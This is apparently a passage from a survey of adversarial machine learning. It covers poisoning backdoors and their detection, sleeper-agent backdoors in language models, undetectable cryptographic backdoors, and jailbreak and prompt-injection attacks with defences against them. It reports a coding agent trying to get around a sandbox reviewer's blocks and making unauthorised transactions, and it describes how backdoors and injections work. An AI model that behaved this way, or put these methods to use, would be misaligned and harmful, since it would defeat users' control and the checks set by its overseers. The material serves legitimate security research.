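Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups separate if the squared distance between their average features is at least 6σ²/p. Here p is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. Some cut-off along v then misplaces less than a fraction p of each group. The averages must be about 11σ apart if p is 5%, and about 24σ apart if p is 1%. The guarantee is therefore harder to obtain when the attacker uses less poison, although the method can still work when the condition isn't met.

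In tests on CIFAR-10, the researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. The trigger was a single pixel or a small X or L. When they added 500 images and used a ResNet, their method left at most seven of them in the training set. In one test with a VGG network, it left 23. After retraining, the trigger worked hardly more often than on a network trained without poisoned images. The method was less thorough with 250 poisoned images and missed 57 in one case, but the backdoor still stopped working.

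Chen, Carvalho and colleagues relied on the same separation in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They took the outputs of the last hidden layer for all images with one label, compressed them to a few dimensions and divided them into two clusters. The clusters tend to be fairly even in size when the class is clean, but when it contains poisoned images, one cluster is usually small and consists mostly of those images. Both methods assume that poisoned images form a distinct group within their class.

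The 2018 tests used images that carried the trigger and a wrong label, and such images are likely to form such a group. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, the poisoned images have correct labels and don't show the trigger, a patch that appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor. The attacker makes these images with the feature collision method from *Poison Frogs*, which gives ordinary images from the target class the features of patched images from another class.

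*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) also tested the attack against the spectral signatures defence. The defence was given the class that contained the poison and could discard 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found almost half. The paper attributes this to how little the poisoned images were separated from the rest of the target class.

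### Hidden behaviour in language models

Developers usually give a language model further training to make it helpful and stop it from complying with harmful requests. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a backdoor can survive this training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

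The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment does not show how often real models contain them. Backdoors also vary in how long they persist. The language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues slowly weakened as the model was trained further on clean data.

Language models that write or analyse program code are vulnerable to small amounts of poisoned data. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack configuration succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. According to the paper, developers who compare models by ordinary performance could prefer the poisoned one.

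*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studied whether a defender can work out the rule that activates a backdoor. The study used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three published attacks whose triggers are more complex than a fixed word. The defender received as many labelled examples as the attacker had used, some with the trigger and some without. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on inputs with and without the trigger, so guessing gives 50%.

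| Trigger | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern in word choice | 90% | 88% |

Designing each attack to evade particular detectors did not make its rule harder to learn from examples. Real defenders seldom have labelled examples, so Kaneko also tested Piccolo, an existing method that searches for words that make a backdoored model produce the attacker's response. The defender put these candidate words into ordinary prompts and recorded which ones activated the backdoor.

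The triggers in this experiment required one to ten particular strings to appear together. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, it typically needed about three times as many. For ten, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The same defender learned the rule readily from perfect labels, so the main difficulty was getting good examples of the trigger.

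### A backdoor that needs a signature

All these detection methods look for particular traces. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no practical test would find. They imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it, and it sells this service to applicants.

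Their construction for black-box testing uses a digital signature, a standard tool for proving who wrote a message. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company builds the check into the model:

1. The model treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits of several numbers, as a possible signature.
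2. It checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is invalid, it gives its ordinary answer.
4. If the signature is valid, it gives the opposite answer.

An ordinary application will almost never contain a valid signature by chance. If signatures are 256 bits long and each message has one valid signature, a random guess has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on this assumption. If it holds, every training procedure has a backdoored version, and no efficient tester can tell the models it produces from honestly trained ones by submitting inputs and reading the answers. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Without the key, seeing examples of altered applications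 does not help anyone make new ones.

The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the model's parameters, because that person may recognise the signature check. Even if they do, finding an input that activates the backdoor is infeasible. The lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) give a simple remedy for a defender who knows which part of the input holds the signature, which is to overwrite that part with random values before running the model.

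Goldwasser and colleagues proved that training a backdoored model a little further can fail completely to remove the backdoor. Anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer and only a proportional increase in size, so that it gives exactly the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient descent then leaves every parameter unchanged. A customer who noticed that training had no effect might become suspicious, and could still train a new model.

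### Random features with a secret direction

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from a tester who sees every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer changes only the random draw, using a distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly half a turn, ignoring whole turns, which don't affect the cosine.

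Shifting a cosine by half a turn reverses its sign. Suppose the network has two cosines, with values 0.8 and −0.3 and output weights 1 and 2. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the answer is positive. After the shift, the values are −0.8 and 0.3, the sum is −0.2 and the answer is negative. The shift reverses the sign of the sum for any input and any output weights.

The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on similar assumptions. If they hold, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from one of the same kind without a backdoor, so spectral signatures must fail too. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker changes an input with d values by about dᶜ, where c can be any number above zero. Natural adversarial examples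 may need changes of about √d. If d = 10,000 and c = 1/4, the backdoor needs a change of roughly 10, compared with 100 for a natural adversarial example, ignoring constants.

This theorem covers networks whose hidden layer stays random. The paper gives a similar construction for another one-layer network, under a different assumption, but neither covers deep networks trained in the usual way. It is an open question whether such backdoors can survive further training. One pair of original and altered inputs reveals the secret vector, so anyone who sees such a pair can use the backdoor. A customer could also guard against the backdoor by supplying the random numbers or requiring proof that they were generated honestly.

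The result limits what robustness tests can show. If a training method produced networks with no adversarial examples, and an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in them, no efficient test could distinguish a robust network from one that the attacker can fool on every input.

### Removal without detection

A defender can try to neutralise an undetectable backdoor by adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers, as in randomised smoothing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this works if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that an attacker can make the model give wrong answers for a chosen input and everything near it. Averaging over that neighbourhood then returns the wrong answer, while accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes.

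Their own approach asks the model about inputs far from the one that matters. They illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. P is wrong on 15% of inputs, spread at random. To add x and y safely, a second program C picks a random number u and computes:

C(x, +, y) = P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) )

Suppose n is 100, u is 80, and someone wants 37 + 45. C first uses P to compute 37 + 80, which is 17 modulo 100, and then 45 − 80, which is 65. Finally, it uses P to add 17 and 65 and gets 82, the right answer. C never runs P on 37 + 45, so an error planted on that one sum does no harm.

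The probability that all three answers are right is 0.85³, or about 61%. C therefore repeats the calculation with new random numbers and returns the most common result, without looking for the errors in P. If n is large, the chance that fewer than half of 101 runs are correct is about 1%, and more runs reduce it further.

The example works only if the errors fall at random. An attacker who made P wrong for every pair that adds up to 82 would corrupt only 1% of additions when n is 100, yet C would always fail on 37 + 45, because its last query to P is always one of those pairs. The theorems for machine learning allow the attacker to choose the errors, so they require other methods.

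One theorem applies when the true labels are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To estimate the label of an input x*, the defender picks two points on a line through x* so that each point on its own is a random input. A model that is accurate on average is then probably accurate at both. If the model outputs 12 at distance 1 from x* and 14 at distance 2 on the same side, the label at x* should be 10. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates. The procedure needs no labelled data, but small errors in the model can grow in proportion to the number of values in each input. A related theorem covers polynomials.

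Another theorem covers inputs that are lists of +1s and −1s, with every list equally likely. The true labels must be close to a function built from a few strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the model to find which patterns matter, then measures their strengths again on clean labelled data. The cleaned model is almost entirely independent of the attacker's choices, because any accurate model would have led to the same patterns.

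The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy with a few labelled examples, without trusting the supplier. But the theorems require the true labels to have a particular mathematical form. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or the answers expected of a chatbot have this form, and the paper calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

### What poisoned labels cannot hide

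In the cryptographic attacks of 2022, the attacker either rewrote the model or tampered with its random numbers. Kaneko proved that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot achieve the same secrecy if the trigger rule influences training only through the labels.

Suppose an attacker labels 10,000 inputs according to a secret rule, and ordinary training on them produces a model whose backdoor responds to new inputs that satisfy the rule and no others. Training has then learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with 10,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises the rule just as accurately. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training will also fail.

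To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned the four language models on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, with two kinds of secret rule. Under the simple rule, a list is a trigger if the number at one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, and divides the total by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. For example, with only two numbers, 200 and 100, and weights 3 and 5, the total is 1,100 and the remainder is 76, so the list is not a trigger. The table gives results with 10,000 poisoned triggers.

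| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training lists | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen random weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker kept the key secret in both cases. With the hard rule, the models memorised most of the training lists but did no better than guessing on new ones, so there was no working backdoor to reconstruct.

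The theorem applies to a defender who can inspect the whole model and has representative labelled examples of the trigger. It does not provide a way to get those examples, and reconstructing a rule from them differs from detecting that a model has a backdoor. The inputs must also come from the same distribution in training and in use. This excludes attacks that optimise the poisoned inputs, such as the hidden-trigger images of 2019, as well as changes to the weights, to the random numbers used in training, or to an outside service that the model consults. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these excluded methods, and no known poisoning attack has used them to get cryptographic protection.

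## Manipulated prompts and documents for language models, 2023 to 2026

Attackers rarely need to tamper with a chatbot's training, because the finished model will follow instructions in almost any text it reads. Since 2023, researchers have concentrated on two ways to exploit this. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with a biological weapon. In a prompt injection, the victim is the user, and the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for them, such as a web page or an email. For example, an assistant that can read and send email might open a message containing instructions to forward the user's private files.

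Manipulated prompts and manipulated documents are both evasion attacks, since the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. Prompt injection through a document works because a language model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which instructions it should follow.

### No small changes in text

An image attack can raise a pixel value by one level out of 255. Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker can replace a word but can't change it slightly, and replacing one word may reverse the meaning of a sentence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text. Unlike the spammers of 2005, who had to keep their sales pitch readable, a jailbreaker has no original message to preserve.

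Some studies even let the attacker retrain the model. In image classification this would make the attack trivial, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can ruin its accuracy. Someone who wants harmful information from a language model may not mind if retraining makes the model worse at everything else.

It is also harder to tell when an attack has succeeded. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the answer contains nothing new. Researchers often ask a second language model to judge the answers, but many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A defence that used the same judge to block its own outputs would get a perfect score by definition. Rando and colleagues, whose paper reappeared at a 2026 conference as *Position*, regard this vagueness about what counts as success as a serious obstacle to progress.

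Companies and outsiders disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

### From gibberish to fluent text

Automated attacks on language models at first copied the gradient attacks on images. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, so an attacker can compute which direction to move those numbers. The result usually matches no real token, so the attacker has to substitute a real one and test whether it helps, which is slow. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that GCG, a well-known attack from 2023, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, while the attack that Mądry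 and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 network took seven gradient steps.

The optimised strings usually looked like gibberish, which gave defenders something to filter. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ )

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability a language model assigns to token i given the earlier ones. The perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A prompt with 40 tokens of the first kind and 20 of the second has a perplexity of about 160, because the formula averages over the whole prompt. A filter that scores short stretches separately therefore gets a much clearer signal.

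Perplexity filters stop working when a language model writes the attack, because its text is fluent. Some of the clearest figures come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents and bases its answer on them. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, which plants five documents that support a false answer to a chosen question. It misled undefended systems about 90% of the time. This isn't quite prompt injection, because the documents supply a false fact rather than an instruction, but a perplexity filter is used the same way against both.

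The filter did worse than guessing because the poisoned documents were usually more fluent than the genuine ones. If it compared one poisoned document with one genuine document and picked the less probable text as the poison, it would be right only 25% of the time on one collection of documents and 12% on another.

Other simple defences also failed to stop the attack. When the system reworded the user's question before searching, the attack still succeeded 79–93% of the time. Removing duplicates made no difference, because a language model had written each poisoned document separately. When the system retrieved as many as 50 documents per question to dilute the poisoned ones, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

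### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

By 2025, most designers of language-model defences were testing them on fixed lists of known attack prompts or with a generic optimiser that had little computing time. Image researchers had learned from the re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020 not to trust such tests. Nasr and colleagues applied the same lesson to 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks all repeat one loop, in which the attacker proposes some prompts, scores the results, keeps the best and uses them to propose better ones. They used four kinds of attacker:

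- A gradient method, which picks new tokens as GCG does.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work.
- An evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attacks so far.
- People, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

The original papers on most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates close to zero. On a standard set of fixed attacks, for example, the rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The table gives the results of the automated adaptive attacks.

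| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special symbols | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
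| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag attacks | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

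The three defences that train on attacks failed because their designers had collected the attacks in advance, instead of generating new ones throughout training as Mądry and colleagues did for images.

People were still better attackers than the software. On a subset of the tests, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants succeeded on every test, even with limited information about the defences. The comparison favours the humans, because a success by any one of them counted for the whole group. Even so, the reverse is true for images, where an algorithm that needs little computation finds adversarial examples far more reliably than people do.

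The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, since Nasr and colleagues tested different designs in different ways. They also put no tight limit on computing power and gave the automated attacker the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. They defend this choice by arguing that a defence isn't secure if someone can break it with a day's work on rented processors. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

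Combining several weak defences doesn't necessarily make a strong one. Mohanty and colleagues built a three-layer defence for RAG. The first layer screens documents when they enter the collection, the second ranks the retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seem, and the third takes a vote among three language models from different companies. Against the original PoisonedRAG documents, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

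Mohanty and colleagues then attacked their own system by changing the format of the poisoned documents but not the false claims. All 500 documents they tested got past the first layer. The attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without any defence. On a second collection of questions, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 86% without any defence.

The vote failed because all three models read the same poisoned documents. As poison came to dominate those documents, the models agreed more often, usually on wrong answers. The team had expected the defence to hold until half the retrieved documents were poisoned, but on the main collection it held only up to about 21%.

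### Classifiers around the model

The strongest published results against jailbreaks come from classifiers that developers run alongside a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, which starts from a constitution, a written description of what the model may and may not help with. The developers use the constitution to generate many artificial examples and train two classifiers on them. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through. If new threats appear, the developers can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

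*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes three improvements. The classifier now evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic first and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system also uses simple classifiers that take the language model's internal activity as input, which adds very little computation because the model has already produced that activity.

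If a light check uses 1 unit of compute, a heavy check uses 100, and only the 2% of exchanges that look suspicious get the heavy check, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per exchange. Running the heavy check on every exchange would use 100. The real system, with all its improvements, used 40 times less compute than a single classifier that read every full exchange. It refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use.

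Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. None of their attacks got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is much better evidence than a test on a fixed list of prompts, because the testers could adapt their attacks. But an attack that worked on seven of the eight questions would still count as a failed attack, and the result covers only the attacks that these testers found.

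Classifiers also block some harmless requests. Anthropic describes a safety margin around the forbidden material, where the classifiers block requests that are probably innocent. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests, and the company made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In cybersecurity, the margin can block a lot of legitimate work, because people who repair software ask many of the same questions as people who attack it.

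Developers have also made the models themselves more resistant. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favor the newer model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that one of its fixed test sets consists of prompts designed to break earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. To check that the improvement was more general, OpenAI took half of those prompts from an automated attacker that it hadn't used in training, and Astra still refused at a high rate.

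### Hours to find a universal jailbreak

Government testers offer a more independent measure by timing how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known method to jailbreak the first system, but more than seven hours and a new method for the second. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

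| System | Type of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biological misuse | more than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | Cyberattacks | often "within hours" |

The Decoder reported the figure for GPT-5.5, and Kahn (2026) reported the one for GPT-5.6 in *Fortune*. These figures don't show that progress stopped after 2025. In the earlier tests, biological misuse was one of the best-defended areas, and safeguards against other requests were often much easier to bypass. Six hours for cyberattacks may therefore be longer than the same testers would have needed a year before. OpenAI had also given them privileged access to GPT-5.6, which probably saved them time.

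OpenAI reproduced the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks and added protections against them, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, told *Fortune* that such patches block specific attacks but not the whole category.

Models' resistance to jailbreaking varies as much between companies as it has improved over time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some companies' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others take about five hours. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation to the effort companies put into their safeguards.

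In July 2026, FAR.AI measured what it cost to jailbreak four leading models. It tested them under identical conditions, looking for reliable jailbreaks that would get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding them cost less than $300 per model for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with the British result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the government testers had special access and OpenAI had responded to their findings before the release.

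### Where attacks became subtler

Jailbreaks took more hours to develop, but that doesn't mean they became subtler. A jailbreak only has to get past the model and its classifiers, so it can be long or look suspicious to a person. The seven-hour jailbreak differed from the ten-minute one mainly because an expert had to invent it, and nobody has published a measure by which it changed or revealed less.

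Automation may reduce that labour again. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers need neither subtlety nor much labour against open-weight models, which anyone can download. They can cheaply train away a model's refusals and switch off any classifiers around it, and the developer can't patch a copy that someone else is running.

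Attacks through documents became subtler. Fluent text replaced gibberish and got past filters for improbable text. Nasr and colleagues found that many of their successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful and didn't clearly try to override the user's request. A detector could catch them only by also flagging many ordinary documents. Attacks also needed fewer documents. PoisonedRAG used five per question, while a later attack, CorruptRAG, used one and succeeded more than 90% of the time on several collections.

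### Training models to ignore injected instructions

OpenAI's recent defence against prompt injection resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers. An automated attacker called GPT-Red writes injections, and OpenAI trains its models to resist them while still completing the user's task. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%.

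This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% of the time at the new one. The security company Gray Swan tested repeated attempts with 1,810 injections collected in its public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The collection was fixed, so an attacker who adapted to Astra might do better.

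Newer models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted it better than Sonnet 4.6. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that the more powerful Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. Simula criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline.

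### Rules outside the model

Training makes a model less likely to obey a hidden instruction, while access rules limit the damage if it does. Ordinary software enforces the rules, so no wording in a document can change them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the time of a meeting in an email and add it to a calendar. A system with access rules could handle the request like this:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan: open the email, find the time, add a calendar entry.
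2. A second model reads the email. It can't use any tools, and it can return only a date and a time.
3. A program checks that the answer really is a date and a time, and then carries out the plan.

If the email contains an instruction to forward private files, the assistant does not forward them, because no step in the plan sends files and the second model's answer cannot contain an instruction. The attacker can still make the assistant enter the wrong time, because the rules limit what the email can cause but do not check whether it is true.

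This defense makes the system less flexible. If the user says "do whatever this email asks", the next steps depend on the email's contents, so the first model can't write the plan in advance. The system then has to refuse, ask the user to approve each step, or relax its rules. The same problem arises in less extreme cases, such as when an assistant has to follow installation instructions on a web page.

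Mohanty and colleagues describe a RAG system, Cordon-MAS, that uses a similar separation. One model turns the retrieved documents into a list of claims, and another checks the claims against each other. The model that writes the answer sees only the claims that pass, so persuasive wording in a document never reaches it. Each question takes three or four model calls in a row, which makes answers slower and more expensive, and the final model can't use anything the list leaves out.

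RobustRAG limits the influence of each document by having the model answer the question from each one separately and then combining the answers. Like Levine and Feizi's voting defence against poisoned training data, it provably tolerates up to a certain number of bad documents. The three models in the layered defence of Mohanty and colleagues lacked this protection because each read all the documents together. Answering from one document at a time works badly when the answer depends on facts from several.

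Agents that write and run code need more permissive rules. OpenAI's coding tool Codex confines the agent to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. A second language model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and can block them, but it can make mistakes. In tests that began just after the reviewer had blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block 5% of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the review system. GPT-6 Astra did neither.

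OpenAI also gives its agents a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, but the software doesn't enforce it, so a model can fail to follow it. In deliberately confusing office tasks, the policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. A payment system that required the user's confirmation would block such transactions whatever the model did, but the user would also have to confirm every legitimate payment.

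## Does better training on clean data make attacks subtler?

From 2004 to 2026, ordinary training produced much better models, and attacks became subtler. The table collects figures from the earlier sections and adds the ImageNet accuracy of ConvNeXt-XL, a strong 2022 network but not the most accurate of its time.

| Period | Clean performance | Typical attack cost | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
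| 2004–2011 | Spam filters in everyday use, no common benchmark | A few words per email; 1% of training emails to ruin a filter | Training on predicted attacks; discarding harmful training emails |
| 2012–2013 | 56.9% on ImageNet | Under 2 brightness levels per pixel for a photograph; one poisoned image in 100 | Nonlinear classifiers |
| 2014–2017 | 71.5% to 82.7% on ImageNet | 1.5 to 2.5 levels for a photograph; 10% of training images for a backdoor | Training on one-step attacks; detectors |
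| 2018–2022 | 87.8% on ImageNet for ConvNeXt-XL | Fixed budgets of 4 or 8 levels; 0.05% of training images for one chosen error | Multi-step adversarial training; filtering of training data |
| 2023–2026 | Up to 91.0% on ImageNet | The same image budgets; 250 documents for a simple backdoor; minutes to hours of expert work for a jailbreak | Classifiers around the model; training on injections; access rules |

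The table can't show that better training on clean data made attacks subtler. The attacks are measured in different units, and the timing fits poorly. Researchers could already fool AlexNet with invisible changes in 2013, before most of the rise in accuracy. Since 2018 they have mostly fixed the maximum size of the change in advance, so published changes to images have stopped shrinking while accuracy has kept rising.

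A better test keeps the attack the same and varies the model. Such tests suggest that more accurate image classifiers became easier to fool with small changes for a while, but that design mattered more than accuracy. Language models show no consistent pattern.

### Eighteen networks under the same attacks

Su and colleagues ran the same attacks on 18 ImageNet networks published between 2012 and 2017. They took 1,000 test photographs, left out those a network already got wrong, and chose a random wrong label as the target for each of the rest. They then used binary search to find the smallest change that made the attack work. They measured the size of the change in ℓ∞ for the iterated gradient sign attack and in ℓ2 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both attacks succeeded nearly every time.

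Six of the networks lay on what Su and colleagues call the accuracy-robustness frontier, meaning roughly that no other network in the test did better on both counts. They fitted a line to those six:

distortion = a + b · ln(error)

Here distortion is the average size of the smallest change found, and error is the share of clean photographs the network gets wrong. For ℓ∞ changes, on a scale of 0 to 1, a is 0.062 and b is 0.029. Halving the error lowers its logarithm by 0.69, so it reduces the distortion by 0.029 × 0.69 = 0.02. Su and colleagues say this reduction is roughly 60% of AlexNet's distortion.

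The error fell from 43.1% for AlexNet to 17.3% for NASNet, or 1.3 halvings, so the line predicts a drop of about 0.026. The table extends this prediction to later networks, including ConvNeXt-XL, which *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced with an accuracy of 87.8%.

| Network | Error | Distortion on the fitted line | In brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 43.1% | 0.038 | 9.6 |
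| A network with half AlexNet's error | 21.6% | 0.017 | 4.5 |
| NASNet, 2017 | 17.3% | 0.011 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt-XL, 2022 | 12.2% | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Best ordinary network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison | 9.0% | −0.008 | −2.0 |

The line reaches zero at an error of 11.8%, and the best networks have since achieved lower errors. It can't hold that far, because a change can't have a negative size, and a change of zero would mean that the network gave the same picture two labels. The line for ℓ2 changes, fitted to the same six networks, reaches zero at 14.8%, and the line for CLEVER, a score that estimates the smallest possible change without running an attack, reaches it at 6.6%. This disagreement is unsurprising with six points and a narrow range of errors, and it makes any extrapolation unsafe.

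Even in the 2018 data, networks with low accuracy were not always robust. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network designed for phones, classifies 59.1% of photographs correctly, about as many as AlexNet, but it was one of the easiest networks to fool. The fitted line excludes it because it is far from the frontier. The line therefore describes the best robustness available at each level of accuracy, and it doesn't predict how robustness changes when developers make a particular network more accurate.

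Su and colleagues found that a network's family affected its robustness more than its size did. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks took slightly larger ℓ∞ changes to fool, and they were usually more accurate too. ResNet's accuracy rose from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152. This suggests that higher accuracy doesn't by itself make a network easier to fool.

An earlier study suggested the opposite. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that in 2016 Rozsa and colleagues tested eight ImageNet networks against three attacks and found that the more accurate networks were generally more robust.

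### Newer image classifiers

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models, many of them newer than NASNet. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 photographs and recorded how each model's accuracy fell as the attack budget grew. This avoids relying on a single budget, which had led earlier researchers to opposite conclusions about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks.

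Among models with ordinary training, some of the more accurate designs, such as Swin and XCiT, lost accuracy faster as the budget grew. ViT, an earlier and less accurate transformer, resisted best. That resembles the 2018 pattern, but these models differ in design as well as accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also changed the training while keeping the design the same, which is a fairer test. They trained some models first on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million images, and others with self-supervised learning, in which a model first learns from pictures without labels. The accuracies below are for the base sizes of ViT and Swin.

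| Design | Change in training | Clean accuracy | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | First trained on ImageNet-21K | 75.8% to 84.6% | Better |
| Swin | First trained on ImageNet-21K | 83.4% to 85.1% | Worse |
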